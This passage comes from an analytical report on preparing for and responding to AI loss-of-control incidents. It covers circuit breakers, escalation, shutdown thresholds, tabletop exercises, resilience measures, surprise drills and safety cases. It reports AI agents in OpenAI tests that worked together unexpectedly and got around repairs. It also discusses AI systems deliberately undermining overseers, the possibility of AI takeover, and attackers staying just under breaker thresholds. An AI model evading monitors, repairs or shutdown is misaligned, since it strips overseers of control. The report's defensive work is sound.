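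An AI company could easily copy the 24-hour rule. At OpenAI, one team's observation in late May had still not reached the leaders who handled the July outage. But Finkel helped run the practices he describes, gives no measure of their effect, and admits that training in the learning system has been uneven. The practices also did not stop Hamas from surprising the Israeli army in October 2023, although they are mainly meant to speed up recovery, not to predict attacks.

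### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's framework applies similar thinking to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be impossible, no response plan can help, so any useful work has to happen beforehand. Among the extremely costly cases, Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as trading agents reacting to one another too fast for people to step in, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines the people in charge.

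For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic limits that people set up in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave a safe range. Disconnecting the agents from each other may be enough to end the accident. Against an adversary, Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, a series of increasingly severe measures that officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they confirm the threat is gone.

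| Severity | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no major limits on infrastructure | Automatic off switches, isolation, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the rogue system |
| Class 1: major limits | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting networks, denying access to computing, international action |
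| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Officials should move up a class only when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the stronger measures would do. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic breakers, because a false alarm could itself be a disaster.

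Distinguishing accidents from adversaries is useful for planning but may be hard during an incident. People who mistake an adversary for an accident will reset the breaker and let the adversary continue, while the opposite mistake may keep hospitals offline needlessly for weeks. The agents in OpenAI's July tests fit neither type neatly. Nobody had intended them to work together, as in an accident, but they also got around repairs, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the types overlap and that the framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident or tell the types apart.

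### Making a shutdown bearable

Leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown that would cut off food, medicine or heating. Gruetzemacher therefore argues for preparing society to withstand the response as well as the incident, starting with food supplies.

Suppose a regional shutdown costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if a suspected AI incident is real. On expected cost alone, an official should order the shutdown once the probability that the incident is real passes 10%. If backup systems reduce the shutdown's cost to $200 million, the threshold falls to 2%, so the official can act sooner, on weaker evidence.

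Switching AI off is probably becoming more disruptive. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people can guard against the risks. Each service that can't run without AI gives people another reason to delay shutting it down.

Gruetzemacher also suggests that good preparation could deter an AI system from trying to take control, because the system would be less sure of success. This is speculative, and Gruetzemacher notes that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks anyway.

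In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue more broadly for resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to protect itself in many ways besides making the models safe.

### What officials did in exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, has concentrated more on detecting incidents and deciding what to do, while Gruetzemacher's work deals mainly with the response once people know they have lost control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend shared criteria for detection, practised procedures for escalation, and containment that is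 "rapid and flexible".

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises in which researchers and current and former officials played the US president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants wanted to confront China if it had launched the attack, but to cooperate with China if a rogue AI system had. They couldn't prepare for both at once. When the scenario moved forward a week, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack.

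Some actions made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. NATS's flight limits would be another example.

Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had similar trouble in a scenario about criminals misusing an AI model. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that participants without agreed triggers spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. These exercises are good at revealing missing plans, but they are weaker evidence about what would work, because participants only discussed their decisions and no real system had to respond.

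### Plans that still depend on a list

Agreed triggers save time, but someone has to choose them in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warnings by level, and the signs of level 4 include three or more listed indicators in a single case. Unfamiliar behaviour that matches no indicator would not count towards the three. Gruetzemacher also calls for an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep control recoverable, but accepts that experts would have to keep revising it.

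Officials can also plan for a broad category of events. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Such a broad category can cover an event nobody has imagined, but it doesn't specify when officials should act. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that uncertainty about the scenarios means officials need to be nimble and respond quickly. That is sensible, though a quick response depends on people already having the authority and tools they need.

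An opponent who learns the threshold that trips a breaker can stay just below it. If the breaker trips at 1,000 bank transfers an hour, an attacker can make 900. The bank could keep the figure secret and change it occasionally, although secrecy would make the breaker harder for outsiders to check. The bank should also let staff halt transfers on suspicion, whatever the count.

No-regret responses depend least on the list. An AI company could decide now that in any serious and unexplained incident, it will save its records, stop agents from making permanent changes, and move its responders to a communication channel that no agent can read. Some participants in RAND's exercises saw the need for such a channel when they realised that a rogue AI system might have compromised the ordinary ones. Responders would have to set up the channel and practise using it beforehand, because an opponent already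 reading their messages could see them arranging a new one.

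## Can adaptive capacity be tested and written into a safety case?

Companies can test parts of their adaptive capacity and use the results in a safety case, but the results only support claims about surprises that resemble the ones in the tests. Robustness is easier to test. To find out whether a monitor can handle twice its usual traffic, its owners can double the traffic. They can't arrange a fundamental surprise, because they would have to think of it first. So they either measure resources that ought to help in a surprise, such as spare time and trained reserves, or stage events that surprise the staff but not the organisers.

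### Four measures and what they miss

The most exact measure comes from flight control. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, define capacity for manoeuvre as the distance between the current setting of an actuator, a device that moves a part such as the rudder, and its limit:

remaining share = 1 − (current setting ÷ maximum setting)

The aircraft's remaining capacity at any moment is the smallest share of range left in any of its actuators. A rudder turned 17 degrees out of a possible 25 has 32% left. If another control surface is turned 18 degrees out of 20, it has 10% left, so the aircraft's remaining capacity is 10%. In simulated flights with severe faults, an airline pilot and several students used this measure to decide when to step in. The aircraft then followed its commands more closely and kept more capacity in reserve.

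Taking the smallest share is a good idea for oversight too. Suppose a company's reviewers have 40% of their time free, but the only engineer who can revoke an agent's access is fully occupied. The average free share is 20%, which looks comfortable, but the smallest is zero. But the measure works only if people know every limit that matters. A surprise may require something nobody was tracking, such as a person who can read an old database format.

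Woods and John Wreathall borrowed another measure from materials engineering. Engineers plot how far a metal bar stretches as the load on it grows, and Woods and Wreathall do the same for an organisation as demand on it grows. At first, staff absorb the extra work by ordinary means. Then they can keep up only by finding more resources or reorganising, and eventually they can't keep up. For the reviewers who could clear 60 alerts an hour alone and 100 with help, the curve would bend at 60 and break at 100. But an organisation's stretch has no natural unit, and a team that can clear 100 familiar alerts an hour may still mishandle an unfamiliar one.

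Erik Hollnagel's resilience assessment grid is a questionnaire about an organisation's potential to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. The general version has 64 questions, and users turn the answers into scores from 1 ("deficient") to 5 ("excellent"), as *Measurement of resilience potential* explains. Hollnagel doubts that anyone can measure resilience directly and offers the four potentials as stand-ins.

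Users adapt the questions to their own workplace, which makes the scores hard to interpret. *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare* (Safi, Thude and colleagues, 2022) describes a British version in which 23 of the 37 questions concerned responding and only 3 concerned anticipating. Suppose a unit scored 5 on all 23 questions about responding and 1 on the other 14. Its average across all 37 questions would be about 3.5, between "acceptable" and "satisfactory". Averaging the scores for each potential first, and then averaging the four results, would give 2, or "unacceptable". The scores also depend on who answers. *The resilient potential behaviours in an Internal Medicine Department* reports that questions about anticipation were not relevant to front-line staff, because they concerned managers' work.

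Safi and colleagues found 12 studies that used the grid in healthcare. All reported that it was helpful, but only two reported that anyone had made the improvements it suggested. In the only study that used it repeatedly, a Canadian emergency department discussed the grid at monthly meetings, chose ways to track its own performance and drew up an action plan. This is probably the best way to use the grid. Hollnagel doesn't consider it suitable for comparing organisations, so a regulator shouldn't use it to rank AI companies.

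A simpler measure is how long reserves take to start useful work. This time should be measured from the start of the trouble, because responders often call for help late. At the software company that Cook and Allspaw describe, engineers in long or severe incidents delayed calling the support group, or never called it, because they were absorbed in the problem or overconfident. A member of the group then wrote a program that automatically paged a support engineer when an incident reached a certain length or severity.

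A reserve can wear out while its response time stays the same. The support group began with eight members, and as people dropped out, the others were on call more often. If four had left, each remaining member would have been on call one week in four instead of one in eight, but a timed drill might have shown the same response time. The company eventually had to recruit and train new members and reward them for the work.

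### How little the measures agree

Researchers have proposed many measures of hospital resilience, but they disagree about what resilience is. *What is “hospital resilience”?* (Khalil, Ravaghi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 38 studies and found no agreed definition and few validated tools. Different researchers equated resilience with robustness, agility, business continuity or perseverance. They variously judged it by waiting times, deaths, the strength of the building or the exhaustion of the staff. One index counts how many of 102 indicators are present.

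*Organizational resilience in healthcare* (Ignatowicz, Tarrant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 35 studies, many of which assessed hospitals only before a shock. One study used 490 indicators and another used five broad components. Many of the tools measure preparations, but one of the studies concluded that a hospital can have either preparedness or resilience without the other. If that is right, a checklist of preparations can make a hospital look more or less resilient than it is.

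A precise score can also have little connection to performance. *Validation of a Framework for Measuring Hospital Disaster Resilience Using Factor Analysis* (Zhong, Clark and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 41 Chinese hospitals and produced a formula that gives emergency medical response 61.5% of the weight. Hospital staff supplied the data, mostly by answering yes-or-no questions such as whether the hospital had a disaster plan. The weights came from a statistical analysis of how the answers varied together, not from how the hospitals had performed in disasters. A hospital could therefore raise its score by writing a plan that its staff never read, and so could an AI company scored in the same way.

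### Staging a surprise

In an unannounced drill, organisers stage an event that the playbook doesn't cover. At the company whose agent maintains customer records, they might work on a copy of the database and have a test agent swap the postcodes of customers who share a surname. Observers would record when somebody noticed, what that person first thought was happening, whom they called, and when they limited the agent. The first wrong explanation is especially useful to record because staff can settle on it too early, as OpenAI's responders did in July. However, staff who have had many drills may take a real incident for another one.

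In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault in a running system to test how the software and people respond. Netflix, for example, built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random. According to Woods, some web companies "embrace" small failures even during important periods of business, and afterwards they review what happened without blaming anyone. They expect the next failure to differ from the last, so they use each one to practise general skills, such as recognising an anomaly, stopping it from spreading and deciding which functions to save.

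An AI company could test its oversight by deliberately introducing faults. It might delay alerts for an hour, remove the duty engineer's access, or switch off a monitor while its agents are idle to see who notices. Anthropic's biological safeguards were off for contractors' traffic for about 11 months. If staff had planted one forbidden request in that traffic each week, they would probably have discovered the problem within days. A web company can safely lose a server because others take over its work, but an AI company shouldn't switch off the only monitor on an agent that can do permanent damage.

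*Winter storm STELLA*, by SNAFUcatchers, is the best-known study of how web engineers catch outages, and it describes three cases involving real faults. In March 2017, about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met, and each company's team presented an incident it had caught.

In one case, engineers wanted to set up a single test server, but their change installed a new version of the web server software on several hundred machines, where it failed to start. The service kept running on a few servers whose update process was already broken. Some of the engineers' monitoring tools needed the same software, so those tools stopped working too.

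In another, a program that recorded every command for auditors made the incident worse. A downstream fault had blocked the logging system, so each command on the main server had to wait until the recorder's attempt to write to the log timed out. Even simple commands took minutes. AI companies are adding many more logs and monitors, and any of these could slow responders down in the same way.

All three cases surprised experts who worked on the systems every day. The weaknesses had been there for weeks or months, and each incident came from several parts interacting rather than from a single root cause. A test that shuts down one server at random would not have revealed that a routine change could disable hundreds. Fault injection therefore works best for faults that somebody has imagined, although the staff's response to an ordinary fault may reveal unexpected connections.

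Drill organisers can look for less obvious scenarios with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method associated with Nancy Leveson. Analysts map who or what controls each part of a system, then ask how each instruction could cause harm if it came late, at the wrong moment or not at all. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holtaus, 2026) taught software engineers to use the method to find outages that nobody is looking for, including those that happen when every part works as specified. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes that AI companies share the resulting scenarios with governments for use in exercises. This would give organisers more scenarios, including stranger ones, but the drills would still be limited to scenarios listed in advance.

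### Exercises at AI developers

AI developers have begun to rehearse for disasters, but there is little public evidence of how well they perform. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have been running scenarios in which an AI system causes havoc. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, interprets the war games as preparation for a political revolt against the companies' products. An exercise about public anger could improve how executives make decisions together, but it wouldn't test whether an engineer working outside normal hours can recognise a strange transcript.

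Researchers have asked for more practical exercises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular tabletop simulations, in which participants talk through an emergency, and reviews that don't assign blame. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for tabletop and operational exercises on threats such as model theft and compromised training. These exercises would be worth running, but they rehearse threats named in advance, so success would mostly be evidence of robustness.

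*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses AI emergency exercises held since 2024 as one criterion for assessing incident response. This is a reasonable start, but the assessment would be more informative if it also covered what surprised the participants and how long they took to respond.

### What twenty successful drills prove

Suppose a company runs 20 independent surprise drills and its staff succeed in all of them. If their true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 14%, or one surprise in seven.

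| Drills, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one failure in 20 drills, the limit rises to about 22%. At two a month, a company would need more than 12 years to run 299 drills, and its models and staff would change many times before it finished.

The drills may also be less independent than they look. If the company runs 4 scenarios 5 times each, and staff who succeed at a scenario once always succeed at it again, the 20 drills count as only 4 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 53%.

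The calculation also applies only to surprises like those in the drills, and running more drills can't fix that. Future surprises can't be sampled at random, the way a pollster samples voters from a register, because nobody has a list of them. The company can widen its selection by asking outsiders to invent the events and keeping them secret from the people who built the monitor, but the 14% would still apply only to the kinds of surprises those outsiders could imagine.

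### Adding an adaptive claim

The safety case for the customer-records agent missed about 200 losses a year because its list of misbehaviours did not include the agent's guessing. The company could start to fill this gap by keeping every overwritten detail for 30 days and adding a claim that, if the agent damages records in an unlisted way in at least 1 task in 500, staff will recognise the problem, contain it and restore the records within 30 days.

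The two numbers make the claim testable. A claim that staff can handle any surprise would be impossible to test and almost certainly false.

| What has to be true | Supporting evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recognise the behaviour | They read 100 random transcripts a day, and found the planted behaviour in all 20 surprise drills | Outsiders planted only harms that are easy to see |
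| Somebody decides to act | In the drills, the person on duty paused the agent within a day, including at weekends | A pause costs nothing in a drill but delays customers in a real incident |
| Staff can contain it and repair the damage | Each month they pause the agent and restore 1,000 records within two days | The agent has access to the stored originals |
| Reserves are available | Rosters and timed calls show two trained people free at all hours | Another team counts on the same two people |

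Staff reading 100 transcripts a day would get through 1,500 in 15 days, which would give them a 95% chance of seeing at least one guess. With a day to decide and two to act, they would finish on day 18 and have about 10 records to restore. But if they recognised only half the guesses they saw, they would need 30 days of reading for a 95% chance of recognising at least one, and the first originals would expire before staff could restore them.

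The company can then estimate how much the new claim supports its top claim of fewer than 2 serious losses a year. It already expects about 1 loss a year from listed misbehaviours. If q is the chance that an unlisted behaviour like the guessing appears in a given year, and each one would cause 200 expected losses without the adaptive claim, the expected total is 1 + 200q. That stays below 2 only if q is under 0.5%. If staff miss 14% of such behaviours, the highest plausible rate given their drill results, and repair all the damage from the others, the total falls to 1 + 28q, which stays below 2 as long as q is under about 3.6%.

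The drills have therefore made the safety case about seven times as tolerant of unlisted behaviour. The company still has to argue that q is under 3.6%, but it has no good way to estimate q. It should state this as an unresolved doubt.

Experience elsewhere raises some doubts about the claim. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two AI researchers who warn that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". The company should therefore check that its monitor covers every place where the agent runs. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI capabilities. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an earlier proposal for responding to AI incidents, warned that people may be unable to keep up with rapid failures unless some of the response is automatic. For example,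 the 30-day claim wouldn't help if the agent could publish the whole database in a minute.

The drills should cover more than pausing the agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, lists what a response in that setting should support, including quarantine, preserving evidence, falling back to manual work, coordinating with suppliers and reporting to authorities.

Finally, the company needs to decide in advance when it will withdraw the case. It could withdraw it if staff fail a drill or a restoration test, if the reserve falls below two people for more than a day, or if a customer discovers an unlisted behaviour before the staff do. A new model version or wider permissions should also trigger withdrawal, because the old drills tested a different agent. After any of these, the agent would lose permission to change records until somebody outside the product team signed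 a revised case. Software of the kind Lee and colleagues propose could track most of these conditions, but the company would still have to withdraw the case when one was met, even if a large customer was waiting.

### Is resilience just another name for success?

Much of the research on resilience can be criticized as circular. Researchers find a team that coped with a surprise, call it resilient, and then explain its success by its resilience. If the same team had failed, they could have called its improvisation a reckless departure from procedure. Because this kind of explanation can fit either result after the fact, it can't predict whether a team will cope.

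Woods replies that the evidence comes from failures as well as successes. Researchers compare cases in which people built up the capacity to stretch with cases in which they lost or exhausted it. These comparisons are better evidence than success stories alone, but the researchers usually know the outcome before they judge how much capacity was there. In the STELLA cases, the teams chose their own incidents, and each team had stopped the trouble before it became an outage. The study is therefore weak evidence of which habits separate good teams from bad ones, though it is good evidence of how experts search for a fault.

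Hollnagel proposes assessing the potential for resilience before anything happens. This avoids the circularity only if someone later checks the predictions against what happened. Researchers could rate ten oversight teams, give them all the same surprise drill, and see whether the higher-rated teams did better. They would have to record the ratings before the drill and hide them from the people judging it.

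A more practical worry is that people can use resilience to excuse weak prevention. Managers who admire how well their responders cope may put off fixing the faults that keep those responders busy. *The rise of resilient healthcare research during COVID-19* cites Robert Wears and a colleague on the "tragedy of adaptability", in which local adaptation goes too far. During the pandemic, hospitals looked adaptable partly because they relied on front-line staff to make constant short-term changes, which left the staff physically and emotionally exhausted.

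Resilience engineers can fairly reply that they don't recommend this, and that they study adaptation partly to show managers what it demands. But a safety case still needs a rule against it. The company with the customer records shouldn't be allowed to use its adaptive claim to make up for a failed ordinary one. If its monitor starts missing listed misbehaviours, the company should repair the monitor or restrict the agent, however good its responders are.

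### What the state laws can reveal

Current US state laws require AI developers to describe and report their safety work, but do little to make them show that they can handle a surprise. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois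 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A published framework, like the hospital questionnaires, can show that a response plan exists. Incident reports are better evidence because they describe real events, but a reporting deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, encourages fast reporting and not fast detection. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its incident public on July 21. That was two days after its responders began stopping the tests, but about a week after the intrusion had ended. Incident reports would be much better evidence of readiness if they also gave the date of the first sign, who noticed it, and how many responders were free at the time.

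Reports also leave out most successes. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer whose staff stop a strange behaviour within ten minutes may have nothing to report. Regulators will see more of the failures than of the successes, whereas the engineers in New York presented only incidents they had caught. Estimating how often oversight works would require counting both failures and successes.

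Audits could come closer to a real test of adaptive capacity if auditors ran surprise drills as well as reading documents. An auditor could choose a surprise, keep both it and its start date secret from the developer, and publish how long each stage of the response took. At four drills a year, though, collecting 20 results would take five years, and by then the developer would have replaced its models and probably many of its responders.
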